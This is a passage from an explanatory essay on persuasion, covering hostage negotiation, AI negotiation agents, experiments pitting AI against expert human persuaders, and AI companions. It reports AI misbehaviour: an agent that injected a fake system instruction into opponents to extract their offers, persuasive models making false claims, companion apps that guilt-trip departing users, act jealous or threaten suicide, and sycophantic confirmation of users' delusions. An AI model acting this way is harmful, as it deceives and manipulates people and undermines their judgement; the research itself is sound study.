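4. **Influence.** The person becomes willing to consider the negotiator's suggestions.
5. **Behaviour change.** The person acts on a suggestion, for example by releasing a hostage or coming out.

The model requires negotiators to complete each step before the next, but van der Klok reports that experienced negotiators have sometimes influenced people sooner.

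Published estimates of this approach's success rate range from 80% to 95%, while 78% of armed assaults by police lead to injury or death. Comparing these figures is unfair because police are more likely to storm a building when talks have failed or somebody has started shooting. The success rate also includes people who would have given up anyway once they calmed down.

The circumstances of an incident predict much of how it will end. *Situational Predictors of Negotiation and Violence in Hostage and Barricade Incidents* (Neller, Healy and colleagues, 2021) used FBI records of 7,216 incidents to build two scoring tools, one for surrender and one for violence. Both worked acceptably on cases not used to build them. Pace, Benning and colleagues used the same database and found that features of the incident generally predicted the outcome better than features of the person inside. Negotiation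 succeeded more often when a trained responder made the first contact, and less often when police used a bullhorn. Training may explain the first result, but the second may arise because police use bullhorns mainly on people who won't answer the phone. *Hostage and Crisis Incidents* (2021), a Scottish study, reports that critics have questioned the reliability of the FBI's data.

Armed police severely limit what a hostage-taker can do without a deal. If he refuses to come out, he faces hunger, arrest or being shot, and every option gets worse as he waits. His surrender is therefore partly a response to coercion, even if the negotiator is gentle. The negotiator's skill may determine whether he sees surrender as bearable, which can save lives, but his surrender doesn't show that the negotiator could persuade him if he were free to leave.

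Kidnappers usually hold their victims somewhere the police can't find, so the police haven't contained them. Dolnik (2003) observes that most kidnappings fail to meet at least half of the FBI's conditions for a negotiable incident, yet negotiation has resolved most of them successfully. It has probably worked because kidnappers usually want a ransom, which gives the two sides something to trade.

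### AI agents at the bargaining table

Researchers have begun to test AI against trained negotiators. In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), students on an MBA negotiation course bargained with OpenAI's GPT-5. In 68 negotiations over the price of a property, GPT-5 took an average of 60.3% of the pie. On the used Toyota, that would be worth about $400 more than an even split. But GPT-5 was always the buyer, so part of its advantage may have come from its role.

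In a second test, students negotiated with GPT-5 over a job offer with several terms, and Zhu and colleagues assigned the roles at random. GPT-5 took 46.2% of the pie across 40 negotiations, and the difference from an even split could easily be due to chance. The students had just been coached on this kind of negotiation, and earlier research found that such students perform about as well as professionals. GPT-5 therefore seems to have been at least a match for competent humans, but the tests didn't compare it with the best negotiators.

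AI agents may have a clearer advantage in finding deals that suit both sides. In another job scenario, 23 pairs of students achieved an average of 87% of the greatest possible joint gain, while pairs of GPT-5 agents achieved 96%. Working out which terms to swap is largely calculation, and an agent can do it well without being unusually persuasive.

#### Warmth, dominance and preparation

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for AI agents. Every agent then bargained with every other over a chair, a lease and a job. All ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so differences in their results came from their instructions and from chance. The first report covered about 120,000 negotiations, and the published version covered more than 180,000.

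Agents instructed to be warm and friendly reached more deals, but won less for themselves in those deals than other agents did. Dominant agents won more. An agent can still do better overall on worse terms if it reaches enough deals. In an invented example, a warm agent selling the Toyota reaches a deal in 90% of its attempts and wins 45% of the $4,000, for an average gain of $1,620 per attempt. A dominant agent that wins 55% but reaches a deal in only 70% of its attempts gains $1,540.

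One AI agent was told to win by ruthless tactics and often got no deal because other agents walked away. Another, called Therapist 2.0, was told to build rapport above all and then use what it learned to claim as much value as it could. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), this agent did well at both reaching deals and claiming value. Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, argue that people rarely manage to be very warm and very dominant at once, whereas an AI can be both through thousands of negotiations. They leave open whether human opponents would find this skilful or unnatural.

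The winning agent had instructions to prepare thoroughly. Before each negotiation, it worked out its goals, the value of each issue, when it should walk away, and what the other side probably wanted. It reached a deal 81% of the time and ranked near the top both for creating value and for claiming it. Negotiation textbooks recommend the same preparation, but few people would do it in full before hundreds of small deals.

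Another successful agent relied on a trick that would fail against most humans. It sent its opponents a fake system instruction to list their offers, from first to final, and promised that it wouldn't see the answer. The agent got excellent terms, but its opponents rated the experience among the worst in the competition.

Warmth may not have caused the better results in the competition, because people who wrote warm instructions may also have written instructions that were better in other ways. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, one of the organisers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, since that side may keep negotiating even if treated badly.

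#### Does a better model get a better deal?

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bought and sold real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's staff. In two of the four runs, Anthropic randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, or Haiku 4.5, its smallest. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

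Part of Opus's advantage probably came from better opening prices and competition between buyers. It listed a lab-grown ruby at $60, and rival bidders pushed the price up to $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and let a buyer talk it down to $35.

People barely noticed when they were on the losing side. Of 28 staff who had Opus in one of the two mixed runs and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. If people had no real preference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in three.

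Other experiments found little benefit from better models. Imas and colleagues had people write instructions for agents that haggled over the Toyota, and found little difference between models. The wording of the instructions explained 63% of the variation in results. *LLM Rationalis?* compared four models with human negotiators and found that better models did not bargain better. The models also stuck to extreme positions regardless of their bargaining power, whereas humans adapted. Model quality may matter more in an open market like Anthropic's, where an agent has to choose whom to deal with and what to ask, than in a fixed pairing of one buyer and one seller.

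Opponents may also treat an AI worse because it is an AI. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, had 2,234 people bargain in groups of three, where any two could agree on a split and leave out the third. Humans made every decision, but the researchers labelled some players as AI. In mixed groups, players labelled as AI earned about 18% less than those labelled as human, and describing the AI as acting for a person made little difference. The penalty had nothing to do with skill, and it may shrink or disappear if the other side doesn't know that it is bargaining with a machine.

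## How far do the best persuaders exceed the average, and does AI exceed the best?

An AI that persuades better than the average person could still be far worse than the best human persuaders. How much that matters depends on how far the best are ahead of everyone else. Sales is an obvious place to measure that gap, because companies record how much each person sells.

### Star performers

*Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity* (Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch, 1990) compared the output of people doing the same job. The standard deviation was about 19% of average output in simple jobs, 32% in moderately complex ones and 48% in complex ones. It was considerably larger in sales jobs.

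The size of the gap between the very best and the average depends on the shape of the distribution, which can't be determined from these percentages. If output follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 32%, about one worker in 1,100 produces at least twice the average, and about one in five billion at least three times. *The Best and the Rest* (O'Boyle and Aguinis, 2012) argued that output instead follows a power law, which makes extreme results far more common. Under one such law, for every hundred people who produce a given amount or more, one produces at least ten times that amount.

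O'Boyle and Aguinis studied 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, and found that a power law generally fitted individual performance better than a bell curve. None of the samples consisted of salespeople, although they cite a 1974 argument that a few expert sellers dominate the car, insurance and stock trades.

Critics think that much of this pattern comes from the way O'Boyle and Aguinis measured performance. *On the Distribution of Job Performance* (Beck, Beatty and Sackett, 2014) lists seven conditions that a measure must meet to show how job performance varies. According to Marritt's *The performance distribution in your organisation is not the one you think*, the paper's main demonstration concerned samples taken only from the top of a bell curve. Height, for example, follows a bell curve, but among men over 190 centimetres, most are barely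 over the line and a few are far above it, which looks much like a power law. The researchers O'Boyle and Aguinis counted had all published at least one article in a leading journal, so the sample leaves out people who tried and failed.

Sales figures would be a poor measure of persuasion even if nobody were missing, because they combine several things:

sales = people approached × share who buy × average purchase

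An average seller might approach 100 people, sell to 10% of them and take £1,000 from each buyer, for a total of £10,000. A colleague who does 50% better on all three measures approaches 150 people, sells to 15% and takes £1,500 from each buyer, for a total of £33,750, more than three times as much. Of the three, only the share who buy mainly measures persuasion, and even that depends on whether the colleague works in a rich suburb or a poor one. If a manager gives the best territory to last year's top seller, the gap will grow without any change in skill.

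*Star Performers in Twenty-First Century Organizations* (Aguinis and O'Boyle, 2014) describes stars as the few people who produce a disproportionate amount of output. This description makes sense for a company that wants to protect its revenue, but it doesn't identify the best persuaders.

### Therapists and advertisements

Therapists also try to change people by talking to them. *A systematic review of therapist effects* (Johns et al., 2019) found that differences between therapists explained about 5% of the variation in patients' outcomes, though estimates from single studies ranged from 0.2% to 29%. If patients' outcomes have a standard deviation of 10 points, 5% of the variation means that therapists' average results have a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. Patients of a therapist who is better than five-sixths of the profession would then end up about 2.2 points better off than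 average. This benefit is real but small compared with the differences between patients, and part of it could arise because some therapists see easier cases.

Political advertisements allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers can randomly assign who sees which one. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) tested 49 professionally made advertisements from the 2016 US presidential race in 59 experiments on 34,000 people. Some participants watched a campaign advertisement and others watched one for car insurance. On average, a campaign advertisement moved opinions of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points.

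The advertisements' scores varied no more than they would have by chance if all the advertisements had been equally good. Only four results stood out as large, and three of those were in the wrong direction. If Coppock and colleagues had published only those four, readers might have tried to explain what made those advertisements special.

Larger samples do show real differences between advertisements. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 617 advertisements that American campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people. In the 2020 presidential race, the average advertisement gained 0.8 percentage points of support, and the true effects had a standard deviation of about 0.3 points. If those effects follow a bell curve, the best of a hundred advertisements would gain about 1.6 points, twice the average.

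Finding that best advertisement requires testing. Hewitt and colleagues found that the features popularly thought to persuade voters, such as negative tone, new facts and appeals to anger, predicted very little about how well an ad worked. Features associated with success in the 2018 races for lower offices were not associated with it in 2020.

### Putting human persuaders and AI to the same test

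Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, gave individual persuaders this kind of test. They ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI that tried to win them over, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics, and the effects below are differences from that group.

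The human persuaders ranged from ordinary people to champion debaters. To find talented amateurs, Hackenburg and colleagues held a four-round tournament in which 1,154 people competed to persuade strangers. They invited roughly the top tenth to the main experiment, and 87 took part. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions, and let them choose the ten proposals. The 19 professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The best persuaders in each group could win prizes of up to £1,000.

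| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect on agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the proposals | 6.9 pp |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | The tournament and four days' notice | 7.2 pp |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 pp |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | Another eight hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 pp |
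| AI | Several models | Instructions to rely on facts and evidence | about 13.9 pp |

The AI figure comes from the first two experiments. AI did a little worse in the third, so its lead depends on which conversations one includes. It beat the uncoached debaters by 4.6 points across all three experiments and by 6.0 points in the debaters' own experiment. AI led on all ten proposals. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with between 24% and 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

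This is superhuman persuasion in the sense of a higher average effect, at least compared with these humans in this setting. AI was still far from persuading almost everyone, since it failed to win over about half of the opponents.

The debaters got a second chance with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could chat with it, read its instructions and see which of their own past conversations had worked. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in an old conversation. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and used more facts. Their effect rose slightly, but this could easily be due to chance, and AI still led by 4.1 points.

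The canvassers did about as well as the tournament winners, so their years of experience seem to have helped surprisingly little. Part of a canvasser's skill may be deciding whom to approach and when to move on. Hackenburg and colleagues assigned participants at random, which removed any benefit from screening, and the canvassers had to type rather than speak.

### How much individual persuaders differed

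A group's average could hide a few people who were as persuasive as AI. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore estimated each human persuader's effect in the first two experiments. This gave 318 estimates for 275 people, because each coached debater had one estimate from before coaching and one from after. The highest was 9.9 points, 4.0 points below AI's.

That doesn't mean that nobody's conversations went better than 9.9 points on average. Each persuader talked to only a handful or a couple of dozen people, so luck had a large influence on the raw scores. Someone who happened to meet several open-minded participants would look gifted. Hackenburg and colleagues dealt with this by shrinking each raw score towards the average of the persuader's group:

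estimated effect = group average + w × (raw score − group average)

w = variance in true ability ÷ (variance in true ability + variance due to luck)

This correction can be large. For example, if luck moves the result of a single conversation by about 20 points, it moves a debater's average over 20 conversations by about 4.5 points, so the variance due to luck is about 20. If the debaters' true abilities have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the variance in ability is only about 0.5, and w is about 0.02. A debater with a raw score of 18.3, ten points above the group's average and well above AI, would then get an estimate of only 8.5. Such a large correction is reasonable because, with 56 debaters of equal ability, there would be about an even chance that luck alone gave at least one of them a score that high.

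The result depends heavily on the estimate of how much true ability varies. If true ability had a standard deviation of 3 points, the same debater's estimate would be 11.4. The example uses 0.7, the figure that Hackenburg and colleagues used for the debaters. The debaters' own scores showed no detectable differences in ability, but each debater had so few conversations that moderate differences could have gone unnoticed.

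The tournament results also suggest that the standard deviation of persuasive ability may be more than 0.7 points. If it were 0.7, even a tournament that perfectly identified the best tenth would have raised the average by only about 1.2 points, but the selected laypeople beat the random ones by 2.5. Either ability varies more than that, or much of the gain came from the winners' practice, advance notice and higher pay.

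Hackenburg and colleagues also checked the scores without shrinking them, and three of the 318 were significantly above AI's. If all the humans had been as good as AI, about 16 would have passed that test by luck, so there is little sign of a hidden group of people who matched AI. But 275 people are too few to rule out a very rare talent. If one person in 10,000 could beat AI, a random sample of that size would probably contain none. The debaters weren't a random sample, but they had won their titles by impressing judges, which may take different skills from changing a stranger's mind.

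### Thirty-seven claims in fourteen minutes

AI had an advantage in speed. The debaters wrote an average of 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while AI wrote 294 words in less than a second.

In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some participants an AI that had to write short messages and wait before sending them. The models tended not to follow a fixed word limit, so the researchers adjusted the target every day. If a model had averaged 60 words over the first half of its conversations, for example, they would ask for 42 in the second half to bring the average to 51. The restricted AI averaged 55 words per message with a delay of 92 seconds, and it was only as persuasive as the coached debaters.

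Participants who talked to the restricted AI rated its arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less than those who talked to the unrestricted one. Their ratings of how well it understood them were also lower, but by only about half as much. Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that AI mainly won by supplying more information. They counted about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation from the unrestricted AI and 12 from the restricted one. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims explained only 75%, so false claims seem to have helped too.

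Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were false.

These correlations can't prove that the claims themselves persuaded people. A shorter message contains fewer claims, but it also gives less explanation and may look less expert. The debaters' results also don't fully fit the explanation. Coaching raised their claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies an increase from about three to between four and five. The restricted AI made more than twice as many claims and kept its participants talking for longer, yet it did no better, so the debaters may have been more persuasive per claim.

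An earlier experiment provides better evidence that information matters, because it varied information deliberately. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain, and randomly assigned each conversation one of eight strategies. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Storytelling and other psychological strategies were less effective than facts and evidence, and some, such as appealing to the listener's own moral values, were less effective than the simple instruction.

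More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use information, compared with 78% otherwise. The falsehoods may be a side effect of producing so many claims. A model told to fabricate information became less accurate but no more persuasive.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also gave models information about the listener, such as age, party and reasons for holding a view. This added less than half a point on average. Many fears about AI persuasion assume that the AI will find the right words for each individual, as in Zvi Mowshowitz's description of a system that reads every signal a person gives off. But making many claims increased these models' persuasiveness more than personal information did. A set of 37 claims may include the one that a particular listener cares about, even if the AI can't tell which one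 it is.

Skilled negotiators in Rackham and Carlisle's study gave fewer reasons than average negotiators did, but their opponents could gain money by attacking a weak reason. A paid survey participant loses nothing by leaving a weak reason unchallenged.

### Raising money for charity

Participants can change a rating on a screen without giving up any money, so in the fourth experiment Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children after the conversation. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, which was told to explain what a donation would achieve.

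Compared with an unrelated conversation, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to AI raised it by 21.3 pence. AI's lead over the canvassers was 14.7 percentage points in the share of the bonus donated. AI persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave were more generous. Early accounts give a lower figure because they describe the first version of the study. For example, Clark reports a lead of 10.8 points in *Import AI 462* and calls AI nearly three times as effective.

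On the current figures, AI was more than three times as effective as the canvassers. That ratio is much less certain than AI's lead, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. AI would have been more than ten times as effective if the true figure were near the bottom of that range, but only about twice as effective if it were near the top.

Fundraisers usually ask for larger sums, and from people's own money. A participant may easily give away a pound they have just unexpectedly received, so this experiment can't show how well AI would persuade someone to donate £20 a month.

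### What was left months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments re-rated the same proposals five to ten months after their conversations.

| | Straight after the conversation | Five to ten months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp |

The first column covers only the conversations that people rated again, so its figures differ slightly from the earlier ones. AI's remaining effect of 1.9 points is probably real, but the humans' 0.4 points could easily be due to chance. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating to Save the Children about four and a half months later.

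In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. In the later study, 14% of the AI's effect remained after a longer gap. The models and issues differ, so it is risky to treat these figures as points on the same decay curve, but they suggest that most of the loss happens early and that a small part of the effect lasts.

An effect of 1.9 points from one 14-minute conversation could still matter in politics. If every point of agreement translated into a point of the vote, a generous assumption, the effect could decide a close referendum. But few voters would have the conversation, and the other side could use AI too. A church or a scammer can counter fading more simply, by talking to the person again the next day. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations with AI would sustain the effect or add to it.

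### Typing to strangers

The participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to read and answer messages. In ordinary life, many people would stop reading at the second long paragraph. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI kept its lead in 45 of the 49 subgroups they examined, based on traits such as age and politics, but none of these subgroups consisted of people who would have refused to take part.

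Every persuader in these experiments was also a stranger to the participant, so none had the advantage of a friend. Mormon missionaries were hundreds of times more successful in the home of a convert's friend than at a stranger's door. Hackenburg and colleagues say that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested.

Text may have put the humans at the greatest disadvantage. A debater who takes 95 seconds to produce 54 words is thinking and typing at about 34 words a minute. People speak at around 150 words a minute, so the same debater could say about 240 words in that time. AI would lose much of its advantage in a spoken conversation, because a 294-word reply takes about two minutes to say aloud, however quickly it was written. If persuasion depends mainly on the amount of information, the gap should be considerably smaller in speech.

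Rapport and status may also help a human persuade someone face to face, although Hackenburg and colleagues cite large studies in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text. The newest models they tested are already behind the best available in December 2026, which may be more persuasive.

### Other contests between AI and humans

AI had already beaten people with an incentive to persuade before the 2026 experiments. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a ten-question quiz for money while a partner argued for either the right or the wrong answer. Human partners earned a bonus when they succeeded. Researchers often cite this work as Schoenegger et al., after the first author of an earlier version.

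Quiz takers chose the answer that Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. Many of them would have given that answer anyway, so accuracy is easier to interpret. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Accuracy fell to 62.4% when a human argued for the wrong answer and to 55.1% when Claude did, about twice as large a drop.

A second model, DeepSeek v3, did about as well as humans overall but better when arguing for wrong answers. That comparison is weaker because the humans came from the first experiment, and Liu and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the two experiments.

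Claude's advantage also shrank by about a point per question, from about 13 points on the first question to about four on the tenth. Most of the decline came on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. Quiz takers who had stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it were less willing to follow Claude afterwards. Quiz takers showed no such change when the persuader was human.

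An AI's mistakes can teach people to distrust it only if people find out about them. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave people a series of conversations with an AI adviser about science and logic questions. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow an always-correct adviser 67% of the time and an always-wrong adviser only 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the always-wrong adviser persuaded them 48% of the time, no less often than the always-correct one.

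Jones and colleagues also compared AI advisers with human ones. Participants followed the AI more often (83% vs. 65%), and flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. The human advisers were other participants, so we can infer little about experts from this result.

AI seems to have less of an advantage when nobody has to answer quickly. Jones and colleagues cite an experiment in which written messages from AI influenced political opinions about as much as those of expert political consultants. Consultants can take their time over a written message, so AI gains little from writing faster. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that an AI conversation was between 41% and 52% more persuasive than a single AI-written message. They predicted in 2025 that AI might surpass even elite human persuaders because it could produce so much information during a conversation, and the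 contests with debaters and canvassers supported this prediction.

### An advantage that cult leaders did not have

None of the famous persuaders won people over by making many factual claims quickly. Jim Jones had years with his followers and, by the end, armed guards. The operators of the big store surrounded a mark with paid actors. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI had 14 minutes and no accomplices, it could not choose whom it talked to, and participants could leave after two exchanges. It changed the views of many more people than Jones did, but moderately rather than extremely.

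AI persuasion most closely resembles the con men's use of false evidence. A participant who reads 37 apparently relevant claims, some of them wrong, may draw a reasonable conclusion from bad information, as a mark in the betting shop did. But the con men needed a roomful of people to stage their evidence.

AI may have other advantages that these experiments didn't measure. In the week-long experiment based on scammers' playbooks, people came to trust an AI more than a human without arguing over facts. When Hackenburg and colleagues held AI to a human's pace, it was only as persuasive as a well-coached debater. The debating result therefore depends on speed, whereas proponents of the argument from exceptional persuaders usually emphasise extraordinary gifts.

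## Can an AI isolate people and make them dependent on it?

In the contests with debaters and canvassers, AI had 14 minutes with each person. An AI companion, a chatbot that acts as a friend or lover, can talk to the same person every day for years. Few recruiters or con men had that much time with someone. But groups that controlled their members also cut them off from other people and made it hard to leave, and software has fewer ways to do either.

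For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people who had begun a romantic relationship with an AI between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen of them also shared excerpts from their chats. Some used companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, and others general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Chen and Hiniker recruited on online forums and approached people who had posted about their AI partners, so the study shows what AI companions sometimes do, but not how often they do it.

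### Isolation

Some of these companions behaved like jealous partners. One objected when a woman mentioned her boyfriend, so she began calling him her best friend. When she went to visit him, the app sent her notifications asking why she was with someone else. Another told a woman not to wear the dress she had picked for a party.

Other companions presented themselves as the better listener. When one woman's parents opposed her going to a concert, her companion said they might not understand how much it meant to her, and promised to support her whatever others thought. But when another participant said she wanted to go out and talk to people, her companion agreed that it might be good for her, and added that she would always have the companion. A group that wanted to isolate her probably would not have encouraged her to go.

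An AI can also damage a relationship by taking the user's side in a quarrel. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. An AI rated each conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or take over the user's decisions. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software. In some of the relationship conversations, Claude called the user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and said what the user should do, although it had heard only one side.

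In experiments by Myra Cheng and colleagues, people who discussed a real quarrel with a flattering chatbot became more certain that they were right and less willing to make up. *Agentic Relationship Harm* (Tan, Igarashi and Echizen, 2026) cites this work as evidence that an AI can reinforce dependence simply by complying, without intent to manipulate.

Most young people who use AI for company are not isolated, however. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of those surveyed, 33% had used AI as a companion, and about 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if the other 7% had all used AI companions, nearly four in five companion users would still have had a strong friendship. People who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but the survey can't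 show whether loneliness led them to AI or AI made them lonelier.

Secrecy can cut someone off from advice even when they have plenty of people around them. A partner who doesn't know about a chatbot can't object to its advice, just as a con man's victim couldn't ask his banker about a rigged bet. The Wheatley Institute's *Secret Soulmates* surveyed 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 and found that 15% of those who were dating, engaged or married regularly used a chatbot that simulates a romantic partner. According to the Institute for Family Studies' *Simulated Soulmates*, most such users had not fully told their human partner, and their relationships tended to be less stable, though people in unhappy relationships may be more likely to turn to an AI in the first place.

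### Time

By a rough estimate, the Unification Church provided 750 hours of its members' company for each recruit who stayed two years. An AI companion can provide that many hours for very little money, at any time of day or night. In Chen and Hiniker's study, companions ended nearly every message with a question, which left the conversation without a natural stopping point.

Some apps also try to delay people who are leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular companion apps. A language model played the user and said goodbye after four exchanges, 200 times per app. Five of the apps replied to the goodbye manipulatively 37.4% of the time on average, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did.

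De Freitas and colleagues then tested such replies on 1,161 American adults. Each participant chatted with an AI for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six randomly chosen replies. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| The AI's reply to "goodbye" | Average time stayed | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| It has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
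| It grabs the user's arm (in words) | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| It complains that the user hasn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| It complains that the user is leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| It exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

The most effective reply worked by making people curious. Anger partly explained why people answered each of the manipulative replies, sometimes only to tell the AI off, and enjoyment explained none of the effect. Many people were also polite to the AI. In a sample of participants who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and one offered to talk again after eight that evening.

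The experiment shows that these lines have an effect, though a small one in absolute terms. The researchers told participants when to say goodbye, so some may not have strongly wanted to leave. Even if the best line added 82 seconds every day for a year, it would keep a user on the app for about eight more hours, whereas a workshop guest might spend 30 hours with the Unification Church in one weekend. In another of the experiments, needy and coercive lines also made people more inclined to give up the app, so an app that relied on them might lose users faster.

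### Emotional dependence

High-demand groups make members depend on the group for affection. AI companions can do something similar, but they can also appear to depend on the user. One woman in Chen and Hiniker's study told her companion every morning that she loved it, and it kept asking whether she really did. When a student mentioned being tired of studying, his companion replied that it worried he would stop talking to it once his life improved.

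Another companion wrote to its user that it would kill itself if she left. She left anyway, but the threat frightened her enough to put her off trying another companion. A different user had created the companion and based it on a mentally ill character in a book, so the threat may have come from the role it was playing.

In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of excessive dependence in 114 conversations donated by users of Character.AI and Replika. The signs included trouble ending a chat and leaving important judgements to the AI. At least one sign appeared in 63.2% of conversations, but in only 9.8% of the users' messages. The first figure depends heavily on how long people talk. If signs occurred at random in 9.8% of messages, a user who sent ten messages would have a 64% chance of showing at least one. Visible harm appeared in 10.5% of the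 conversations, or about 12.

Results from randomised trials are less worrying. In earlier work, De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness, largely because people felt heard. Guingrich and Graziano, in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, had 183 people either chat with a companion or play word games for ten minutes a day. After three weeks, the two groups did not differ significantly in social health or relationships.

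In 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week trial in which 981 people used different versions of ChatGPT. Those who used it most were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, and spent less time with other people. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Chen and Hiniker cite a more recent trial, by Jiang and colleagues, in which a relationship with an AI took time and energy away from human relationships for some groups.

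These trials tested small doses. Ten minutes a day for three weeks is three and a half hours in total, which some users spend with a companion in a single evening. The trials are good evidence that a little AI companionship does the average person no great harm, but they can't show what a year of heavy use does to someone who is already lonely. Researchers could hardly assign anyone to a year of heavy use to find out.

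### How agreement can build a delusion

Sycophancy is agreement that pleases the user at the expense of accuracy. Companies train language models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, and people tend to like being agreed with. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with at least moderate potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions, so training on such ratings could make the problem worse.

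In the severe cases, a user began with a suspicion, such as that colleagues were watching him. Claude agreed, and the user took this as confirmation. He then offered a coincidence or a technical glitch as further evidence, and Claude confirmed that too. Over 30 to 50 exchanges, the story might grow to include relatives and intelligence agencies. Other users came to believe they were prophets. Claude rarely invented the false belief and more often endorsed what the user had suggested.

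A user can reach a delusion this way by fairly ordinary reasoning from a false assumption about the AI. Suppose he thinks there is a 5% chance that his colleagues are spying on him. He also believes that the AI would confirm a true suspicion 90% of the time and a false one only 30% of the time. Each confirmation then triples the odds:

new odds = old odds × (90% ÷ 30%)

After three confirmations he should put the chance at 59%, and after five at 93%. But if the AI would have agreed whether or not the suspicion was true, its answers aren't evidence for it, and he should have stayed at 5%. Five answers from the same AI in the same conversation also aren't independent, since each builds on the ones before. A friend would probably have told him at some point that he was wrong.

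This seems to be rare. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential to distort beliefs, such as confirming a delusion, in 0.076% of conversations. In 0.048%, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief. Some of these users ended relationships or confronted people they thought were conspirators, and most still held the belief when the conversation ended. At 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.048% would mean 48,000 such conversations a day.

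Both rates are uncertain. A user can act on a delusion without telling Claude, which would make the true rate higher. But these cases are so rare that a few false flags could inflate the measured rate. If the AI rater wrongly flagged one ordinary conversation in 2,000, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05%. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels.

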